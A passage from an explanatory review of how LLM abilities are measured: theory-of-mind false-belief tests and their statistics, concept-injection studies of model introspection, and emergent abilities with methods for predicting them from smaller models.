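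The failures were less uniform than the table suggests, because they depended on the wording of the prompt. For the transparent bag, the model gave the correct answer, popcorn, a probability of 58% when the prompt was "She loves eating". Ullman had originally reported a failure on this prompt too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the story. For the prompt about where Mark would look for the cat, the model favoured the wrong answer by only 54% to 43%.

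In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated the transparent-container failure by adding one missing inference at a time to the stories. They collected 20 answers to each of 14 stories. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the basic version, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Accuracy was only 27% when the added sentence said instead that she recognises what the label says, so the extra length can't explain most of the gain.

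Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who sees an object will recognise it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, similarly describes the missing steps as implications of a model of the world. This partly supports Kosinski's reply. However, Millière and Rathkopf would excuse a failure only if the extra demand is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Working out what people know from what they can see is arguably central to theory of mind, so the helpful sentence may have given the model part of what it was supposed to infer.

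Altered stories also need a human comparison. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still considerably better than the models. If a change makes a story harder for people, some of the models' drop in performance may be unrelated to how they represent beliefs.

### Testing whether knowledge affects the answer

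A false-belief task can be scored by whether a model's answers depend on what the character knows, rather than by whether the model solves the task. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this with 41 open-weight models from five families in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one of their 12 scenarios, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is out buying snacks or while he is watching her. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a sentence about where he goes to get it.

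Two more features varied: which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Four features with two options each give 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 passages in total. For each passage, Trott and colleagues calculated the log odds of the original location:

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

A positive value means that the model prefers the original location, which is correct only if David missed the move.

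They then fitted a regression for each model. In simplified form it is

log odds = a + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × verb + b₃ × first mention + b₄ × last mention + error

where knowledge is 1 if the character saw the move and 0 if not. The regression also let the effect of knowledge differ between scenarios, so that a large effect in one or two of them couldn't easily pass for a general one.

To test whether knowledge mattered, Trott and colleagues refitted the regression without the b₁ term and compared the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, where a likelihood measures how probable the data are under a fitted regression. If knowledge had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Because they ran 41 tests, they applied Holm's correction.

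After correction, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, all in the right direction. Their test statistics ranged from 11.9 to 21.4, and even the lowest would arise by chance only about six times in 10,000. Yet average accuracy across the 41 models was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who each read one passage, got 82.7% right.

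A model can reliably show this effect and still answer many passages wrongly, because the regression tests for a difference between averages, while accuracy depends on whether the log odds for each passage fall on the right side of zero. Suppose a model's log odds average +0.75 when the character missed the move and −0.75 when he saw it, and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because wine is more likely to be in some places than others. The model will be right on about 60% of passages. But with 96 passages of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/96), or 0.43. The difference of 1.5 is therefore about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a test statistic of about 12 if we ignore the grouping into scenarios.

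Suppose the same model also has a bias towards the original location that adds 3 to every log odds. Knowledge still makes a difference of 1.5 in the log odds and the test statistic doesn't change, but accuracy falls to 56%. This is again the distinction between sensitivity and response bias, with log odds in place of the evidence that a sentence is grammatical.

More data would make the effect easier to detect without making the model more accurate. As with the 2-back task in *CogBattery*, passing a significance test is much easier than performing well. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to knowledge, but their accuracies ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

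A model's apparent ability can depend almost entirely on the scoring criterion. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, roughly the accuracy that an earlier study had found for GPT-3-davinci-002, which solved only 5% of Kosinski's tasks. People would also solve only about 5% of the tasks under Kosinski's rule if they were right 82.7% of the time and their answers to each prompt were independent. People's mistakes may well cluster, for instance in a few inattentive participants, but we can't tell from Trott and colleagues' data because each person answered only once.

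### What else affected the answers

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same 192 passages in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to study how the effect develops during training. Their results for OLMo 2 13B, one of the best models in the larger study, show how much the wording mattered. The table below, derived from their accuracy figures, gives the share of passages on which the model preferred the original location, averaged over many points in training.

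| Ending of the passage | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% |

A perfect respondent would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Missing the move raised the model's preference for the original location by 18 percentage points when the ending used "thinks" and by 8 when it didn't. Using "thinks" raised that preference by 38 points when the character had missed the move and by 28 when he had seen it. The model's answers depended on the character's knowledge, but more on the verb.

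That may be a reasonable thing to learn from text, because people often write "David thinks" when David is wrong. Trott and colleagues found that human participants showed the same tendency, about as strongly as a typical model. But no model matched the participants in how strongly they responded to the character's knowledge.

Rivière and colleagues also repeated Ullman's question about Mark on a larger scale. For every passage, they asked about the character who moved the object and so always knows where it is. At the end of its main training stage, OLMo 2 13B still favoured the original location when the passage ended with "Marta thinks". It favoured that location more strongly when David had a false belief, although his belief was irrelevant to the question.

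The model was mostly right about where the object started, where it ended up and who had moved it, so it had not simply lost track of events. It did much worse when asked who had first put the object in place, and tended to name the character who moved it later. These results cover all 192 passages, so Kosinski's objection to hand-picked examples doesn't apply. At least for this model, the ability to attribute the right belief to David didn't extend to a second character in the same story.

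### Part of an ability or a different process

Some researchers see a reliable effect of the character's knowledge on the model's answers as a partial form of theory of mind. In their view, the model infers something about what David knows, but other influences, such as the verb, often outweigh it. Others take failures under trivial changes as evidence of a different process. For example, the model may have learned that stories in which someone leaves the room tend to go on to mention the object's original location.

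Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or reaching them by the same kind of computation. They prefer the second meaning and illustrate it with the mirror test. An animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and passes if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for animals.

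The regression can't show which reading is right. Words such as "David watches Marta" are the passage's only way to convey what David knows, so a simple association between "watches" and the new location could produce the same effect. Testers could vary how the character learns of the move, using sight, a phone call, a note or an overheard remark. If the model tracks knowledge, the effect should appear in all these cases, and testers should be able to trace failures to particular missing inferences. If it relies on familiar wording, the effect should disappear when the wording is unusual.

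Evidence from inside the model could help more. If some part of a model's internal state represents what a character believes, changing that part should change the model's answers about the belief but not about reality. The same part should also affect its answers in many different stories. Examining stories that the model gets wrong would be especially useful. If the model represents the character's belief correctly in those stories but something else determines its answer, that supports the partial-ability reading. If the model never represents the belief, its correct answers elsewhere probably have another source.

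In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran some of these tests on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked for either the believed or the real colour. They looked for small parts of the models' internal state that they could copy from one text to another to change the answer.

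They found two such parts. The first holds a colour but doesn't distinguish belief from reality, because changing it affected answers about reality nearly as strongly as answers about belief. The second, which they call a router, is active where the model reads the question and determines whether it reports the believed or the real colour. Copying the router's state from a text about someone's belief made the model switch from the real colour to the believed one in every test. The model gave the believed colour from the text it was reading, not the colour from the text that supplied the router state, so the copied state had changed which fact the model reported rather than simply inserting a new answer.

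The models also seem to use this mechanism when nobody interferes with them. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. Another experiment tested beliefs that a model has to infer, using a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases.

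This is good evidence that some models separate beliefs from facts, and it counts against the idea that they always rely on the overall shape of a familiar story. But the texts were short and very similar. A model could also pass the painting test by using a rule such as "give the colour that goes with the person Carol sees". Steele and colleagues also say they didn't test whether models can predict actions from beliefs. Removing the router gives stronger evidence, though it concerns beliefs that the text states outright.

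The false-belief studies also tested OLMo 2 7B. Averaged over its training, it was right on only 28% of the passages in which the character didn't see the move and the ending didn't mention thinking. The model can therefore separate belief from reality in simple sentences but often fails to give the right answer in a longer story. This fits partial ability better than no ability. But the two results come from different prompts and stages of training, and the interventions didn't cover the passages on which the model failed. Running them on those passages would be a much more direct test.

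Behavioural controls are still necessary, because a score between chance and mastery may reflect neither a partial ability nor a sophisticated alternative. Steele and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B stories about what one character thinks another believes. On one kind of story it scored between 57% and 65%, which could easily be mistaken for a weak ability. The model was mostly choosing by position, so its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on which of the two locations the story mentioned first.

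### Scores of newer models

The classic false-belief stories are now easy for leading models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task, using more than 8,000 four-choice questions. Early models such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, among the leading models of late 2025, scored above 80%. On most questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks, accuracy averaged 90% to 100% across all the models.

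Questions about what another person can perceive were much harder, with a median accuracy of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1's overall score may be slightly too high, because Tong and colleagues used that model to write many of the questions and revised or discarded some on which its answers differed from human annotators' answers.

High scores on familiar stories are also less informative than they were in 2023, because developers may have trained newer models on the published stories and on the alterations that once exposed failures. Ullman expected this and therefore declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models, whose developers can't quietly update them after a failure becomes public.

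New items reduce this problem, and leading models also do well on some of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered all 60 items correctly on Steele and colleagues' painting test. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. A model with a 5% error rate on each prompt would solve only 44% of tasks under Kosinski's 16-prompt rule, if its mistakes were independent.

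## Reports of injected concepts: one success in five and no false alarms

A low success rate can be strong evidence of an ability if the model almost never gives false alarms. An example is research on introspection, the ability to observe one's own internal states. Asking a model about its thoughts is a poor test on its own, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce a plausible description whether or not it matches anything inside them. To check the answers, researchers need to know the model's actual internal state.

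### Adding a word to the model's internal activity

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by changing the internal state himself, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry what the model has computed so far. To find a direction that stands for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

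v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

While the model answered an unrelated question, he added a multiple of v to the activations h in one layer:

h′ = h + α × v

This is concept injection, and α is the injection strength. The prompt stated that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The wording was the same on every trial, so the model couldn't get the answer from the text.

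A second model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept (or something close to it), and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last rule, a model could succeed by reading the concept in its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then said it had noticed the word.

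Lindsey tested 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answers. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for instance, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

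### Ten successes in fifty trials

On a test with equal numbers of injection and control trials, these rates would give an accuracy of 60%, the same as the model that got 60 right out of 100. But here all the mistakes are missed injections. The binomial test uses only the total number of correct answers and gives a p-value of 0.028, while comparing 10 reports of an injected concept in 50 injection trials with none in 50 control trials gives about 0.0006.

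With 100 controls, the evidence is stronger still. If injection made no difference, the ten successes could have fallen on any ten of the 150 trials. The probability that all ten would fall on the 50 injection trials is

(50/150) × (49/149) × … × (41/141) ≈ 0.000009

or about 1 in 114,000. This is Fisher's test, which Hou and colleagues used for the 2-back task. It is slightly too cautious here, because any claim to detect a thought counted against the model on control trials, while an injection trial counted as a success only if the model also named the concept.

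The result is statistically strong mainly because there were no false alarms. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. That difference is slightly larger than the one between 0% and 20%, but it is weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.016 for 50 trials of each kind.

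*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The version trained as an assistant claimed to detect about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms. The base version claimed to detect about 40%, but it also did so in 42% of trials without an injection, so its claims didn't help tell whether a concept had been injected.

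Lindsey picked the best layer and strength from the results, so the p-value needs a correction like the one for the best of many prompts. He tried four strengths at layers spread through the model. If there were 20 layers, he had 80 chances of a striking result, and multiplying the p-value by 80 gives 0.0007. Also counting the nine released Claude models in the study raises it to about 0.006. These corrected values are upper limits, even if results at different settings are correlated. It would take about 5,700 settings to raise the limit to 0.05.

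Selection therefore barely weakens the claim that injection made a difference, but it makes the 20% figure less reliable. If four settings each had a true rate of 15% and were tested on 50 trials each, the highest observed rate would average about 20%. Even without selection, the Wilson interval for 10 out of 50 runs from 11% to 33%.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, dealt with this by holding some concepts back. They tested models that process images as well as text, and showed them a plain grey image during the injection. For each model, they used 50 concepts to pick the best of 35 combinations of layer and strength. At its best setting, Gemma 3 27B detected and correctly named 38% of those concepts and 33% of 100 new ones. The five-point drop could easily be chance with samples of this size, but picking the best setting clearly hadn't created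 the result. The model gave only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

### Some concepts work and others don't

A success rate of 33% seems to reflect nearly constant success with some words and none with others, more than occasional success with any word. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested each of their 150 concepts five times, Gemma succeeded on 32% of the trials. If every concept had the same chance, Gemma should have recognised about 128 at least once, but it recognised only 70. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

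This makes studies with few concepts hard to interpret. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong forum post, reports no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls, but the injection trials used only two concepts. If the 400 failures were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1%. But if a model always recognised one concept in five and never the rest, two concepts picked at random would both fail 64% of the time. The post acknowledges both this weakness and its use of a compressed version of the model.

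Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model on 821 concepts. At the best layer, the model correctly named the concept in 12.9% of its coherent answers. Their scoring was more lenient than the four criteria, which may also explain part of the difference.

In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models he tested did well above chance, but the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately. Lindsey calls the result an existence proof and makes no claim about how general the ability is.

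Some successes that nothing else explains are enough for an existence proof, but a 20% success rate is far too low for a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. The model might still have a narrower capability that covers only certain concepts, layers and injection strengths.

### When the injection itself makes the model say yes

Control trials without an injection cannot rule out every kind of response bias. Adding a large vector might disturb a model and make it more likely to answer yes to any question. Because this bias would appear only on injection trials, it would look just like detection.

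Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often. He also considered whether injecting a concept might make the model more likely to mention it, and claiming to detect a thought was an easy way to do so. When he told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

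Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that were closer to the original. At one layer and strength, Qwen3 235B claimed in 29% of its answers that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. When asked at the same setting whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

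Some of Qwen's yes answers came from a bias towards yes on questions of this kind, and a test with only the original question would have counted them as detections. But at the layers where Qwen said yes more often about itself than about another model, it also said yes more often to the original question than to any of the other control questions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that the model detected some injections at those layers.

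In a smaller model, the bias towards yes explained all of the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compared how much injection raised Llama 3.1 8B's tendency to answer yes to the detection question and to factual questions whose correct answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases were almost identical in size and had a correlation of 0.999.

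Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by showing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten sentences, injecting a concept into one of them, and asking which one it was. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help the model choose a number. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the model averaged 16.8% across all layers and injection strengths, with much higher scores at the best ones.

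### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

If some of the detection is real, we still need to know what the model detects. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately, and counted only coherent answers. The ranges below show how much each rate varied across injection layers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
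| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

(With only 30 control trials, the true false-alarm rate for Qwen could be as high as about 10%.)

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detected that something was unusual but not what it was, and then guessed. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. One of the Claude models Lindsey tested also often chose "apple" in its false alarms.

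One weakness of this inference is that Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to be extremely lenient about which names counted as correct. The grader may therefore have counted near misses as correct, and leaving those out of the wrong guesses would make the model's errors look less related to the injected concept than they were.

The models may have named the right concepts without recognising them. Adding a "bread" vector to a model makes it more likely to write "bread", including when it has claimed to detect a thought and must say what the thought is about. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the testers wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to detect a thought, and stopped just before the concept. The models did not have to detect anything, yet the injected word was the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93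 of 99 in another. Without the injection, one of these words, "lightning", had ranked below 18,000th in both models.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming and detection separately. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, and naming improved more than detection at every layer. The models still gave no false alarms on control trials, even though the transcript now contained an odd word.

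In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in a later layer. Correct names tended to come later in an answer than wrong ones. When the injection was in one particular layer, wrong names appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43, perhaps because the injected vector takes time to push the model away from "apple".

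Steering may not explain every correct name, though. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact concept only 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. The question must therefore have helped Gemma name the concept. The model may have recognised the concept, or the word "injected" may just have led it to name something that didn't fit the context.

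Gemma was the only one of the six models to show this advantage. Qwen3-VL 8B claimed to detect 61% of injected concepts, compared with 9% of random vectors and none of the trials without an injection. But it named only 3.3% of the concepts exactly, fewer than it did when asked for the first word that came to mind.

### Introspection or detecting that something is odd

In Lindsey's experiment, a model's activations are unusual exactly when someone has tampered with them. A model that reacts to anything unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that monitors its own internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to tell these two kinds of model apart with a third kind of trial. They left the activations alone but began the prompt with text such as "You are obsessed with X", where X was a concept.

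Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which rarely gave false alarms on ordinary controls, often classified these trials as injections. This counts less against the models than it may seem to, because the only available answers were "injection" and "no intervention", and neither describes an odd instruction well. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still scored near chance, favouring "injection". Qwen also failed to separate the two kinds of manipulation, and favoured "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B failed this version too, though it had mostly reproduced the original result.

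Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test shows no more than a general sensitivity to irregularity. They hold that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to have a representation of another of its representations. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size, which could detect interventions very reliably without monitoring anything as its own state.

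They also acknowledge that their three-way test doesn't settle this. A model could represent its own thoughts without knowing where they came from, much as people can have a tune in their head without knowing why. It could also learn to distinguish injections from odd prompts using some superficial sign. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the claim that models detect interventions as such, but much weaker evidence about whether they can observe their own states.

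The sensitivity isn't completely general either, because the models notice random vectors less readily than concepts. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much larger before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. Gemma noticed none of 150 random vectors at a strength where it detected 45% of concepts. These models may be detecting a concept that is active but doesn't fit the context. That would also explain why telling a model that it is obsessed with something can have the same effect.

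Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly isn't an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change, the dependence is internal, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They designed a task to meet these conditions. The prompt lists ten labelled words, they inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of that word or answer "none". They score only the first piece of text the model produces, so the model can't use its own earlier output, and no second model has to judge the answer.

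Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right word out of ten in 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% by chance. These scores are for favourable concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 on which each model had done best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common, and their rate depended heavily on the labels. Without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly picked a word 3% of the time when the labels were letters in order, but 87% when they were shuffled digits. A finding of no false alarms therefore applies to the particular model and prompt tested, and may not hold if the wording changes.

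### How the signal reaches the answer

The dispute is partly about how models produce their reports. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced detection inside Gemma 3 27B through two stages. Features they call gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when no concept has been injected. An injected concept activates a very large number of earlier features, each of which responds to certain directions of change. Together, these earlier features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

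Macar and colleagues tested this by resetting the gates to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they supplied the model's claim to detect a thought and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming rely on largely different processes.

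The experiments also make a simple yes-bias less likely, at least in this model. If the model reported some concepts only because their vectors pointed towards "yes", reversing those vectors should make it more likely to say no. Macar and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for two easily detected concepts and injected it in both directions. In 23% of such pairs, the model detected both the vector and its opposite.

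Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their task. A group of middle-layer components influenced whether the model reported a change, while one or two components in a later layer helped select which of the ten words it named. When the researchers reset the middle-layer group, the model mostly stopped naming a position, even if the later components still carried the location.

These results are good evidence that the reports have an internal cause and that the mechanism is more complicated than a general push towards answering yes. But they don't show that the model represents its own state as its own. Many small detectors that switch off a default "no" could be a complex version of the rule that Singh and colleagues describe.

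The two sides accept most of the same facts. Lindsey says that failure is the norm, that the models may have made up much of what they said about their experiences, and that anomaly detection is a possible mechanism. He also says that his experiments give no direct evidence of a representation about another representation. Singh and colleagues accept that the model can't get the answer from the text alone and that the basic result replicates in some open-weight models. They don't claim that models lack introspection. Lederman and Mahowald deny that the models recognise what was injected, but tentatively conclude that the models can introspect. They compare the models to people who notice something in their own thinking and then invent an explanation for it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether noticing that something is odd, without reliably knowing what, counts as introspection.

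### Whether ordinary prompts understate the ability

A model that answers no by default may detect more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked about them. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

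The document also made it easier to tell from the model's output which of nine concepts had been injected. The information about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of about 3.2 for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the concept more probable without the model recognising it. Their objection applies to this measure of naming but doesn't explain the rise in detection.

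Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Signal detection theory suggests that the model needn't have become more sensitive. A hit rate of 63.8% with 7.3% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8. At the same sensitivity, a model with a stricter criterion that detected 10.8% of injections would give false alarms on about 0.1% of control trials, so a test of ordinary size would usually record none. On equal numbers of injection and control trials, the original model would be right about 55% of the time, compared with about 82% for an unbiased respondent with the same sensitivity.

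The habit of denying thoughts therefore seems to meet both of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for blaming a failure on an unrelated demand. It is separate from the ability to detect an injection, and removing it raises performance. But removing it improved detection more than naming. When the original model detected an injection, it correctly named the concept about 43% of the time, compared with about 38% for the altered model.

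Sometimes a change to a model's activations affects something other than its answer. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at reporting changes to their activations. One of them always gave the same answer, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had changed its activations. A simple classifier applied to the activations also detected the changes, though the model may never use the difference that the classifier picks up.

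Training can raise detection much further. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. It raised detection of 100 new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Because the injection layers that worked best stayed much the same, they argue that the vector mainly made the model more willing to report what it already detected. But they trained the vector on 8,000 examples of correct answers to this task, so it may also have taught the model to do something new. The results with an informative prompt, or without the refusal direction, are better evidence of what the model could already detect.

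## Small models near chance: can a later ability be seen early?

When a small model scores near chance, developers would like to know whether a larger version will succeed before they pay to train it, especially if the ability is dangerous. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did about as well as guessing and much larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

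One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Another was MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on it, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

### The jump and the choice of metric

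In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can make improvement look sudden even when underlying performance improves smoothly with model size.

Language models write text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently. If it is 70% accurate per token, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% accuracy per token, that rises to 35%, and at 98%, to 82%. Someone who counted only exact matches would see an ability appear from almost nothing, though the model had been improving steadily. Kosinski's 16-prompt rule had the same effect on the false-belief scores.

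Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answers higher probabilities even while accuracy stayed flat. But they also pointed out that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so the length of the answer can't explain the jump. Each choice is still scored as simply right or wrong, so a small change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The total score should nevertheless rise gradually, unless most answers switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

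Schaeffer and colleagues also reported that most of the metrics used in BIG-bench showed no emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that their criterion for emergence was debatable. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met it, despite the jump of 70 points between the last two.

Later experiments showed that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval, accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same was true of the probability of the correct option and of the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Neither measure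 has a cut-off that could create a jump.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how the model works. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument about metrics misses the point, because neural networks have emergent properties in the same sense as other complex systems in nature. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict when an ability will appear.

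Even a real jump in a test score may reflect something less interesting than the ability the test is named for. To do well on MMLU, a model must know the facts and answer in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sudden improvement on MMLU to the format. In that case, a model's knowledge could grow for a long time without affecting its score, and a different test might detect that growth earlier.

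### Counting very rare successes

When guessing can't succeed, the simplest explanation for a flat score is that the test was too coarse. A model that fails all 100 items may still have a success rate too low for the test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring such small rates. The tester samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2, and divides r by the number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 0.00005. The tester gives up after about 100,000 attempts.

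These estimates are rough. With r = 1 they are also too high on average, because an early success produces a very large estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the average estimate would be about nine times that rate with r = 1 and about twice it with r = 2.

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

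where c and α are constants for the task. The logarithm of minus the log success rate is then a straight line when plotted against log N. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000. The log success rate has shrunk to three quarters of its previous size, and by the formula it will do so again with every further tenfold increase. The next three models would succeed 0.6%, 2% and 5% of the time. On an ordinary 100-item test, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and the third probably would too, although the improvement had been regular from the start.

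Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would do. Their best of four predictions was on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where they predicted a success rate of 0.05987 and the actual rate was 0.05990. The others were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%, the last on the emoji-movie task, where models had to name a film without a list of options. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. It still failed on 94% of HumanEval attempts, so the method accurately predicted a low score, which is a much weaker result than predicting mastery.

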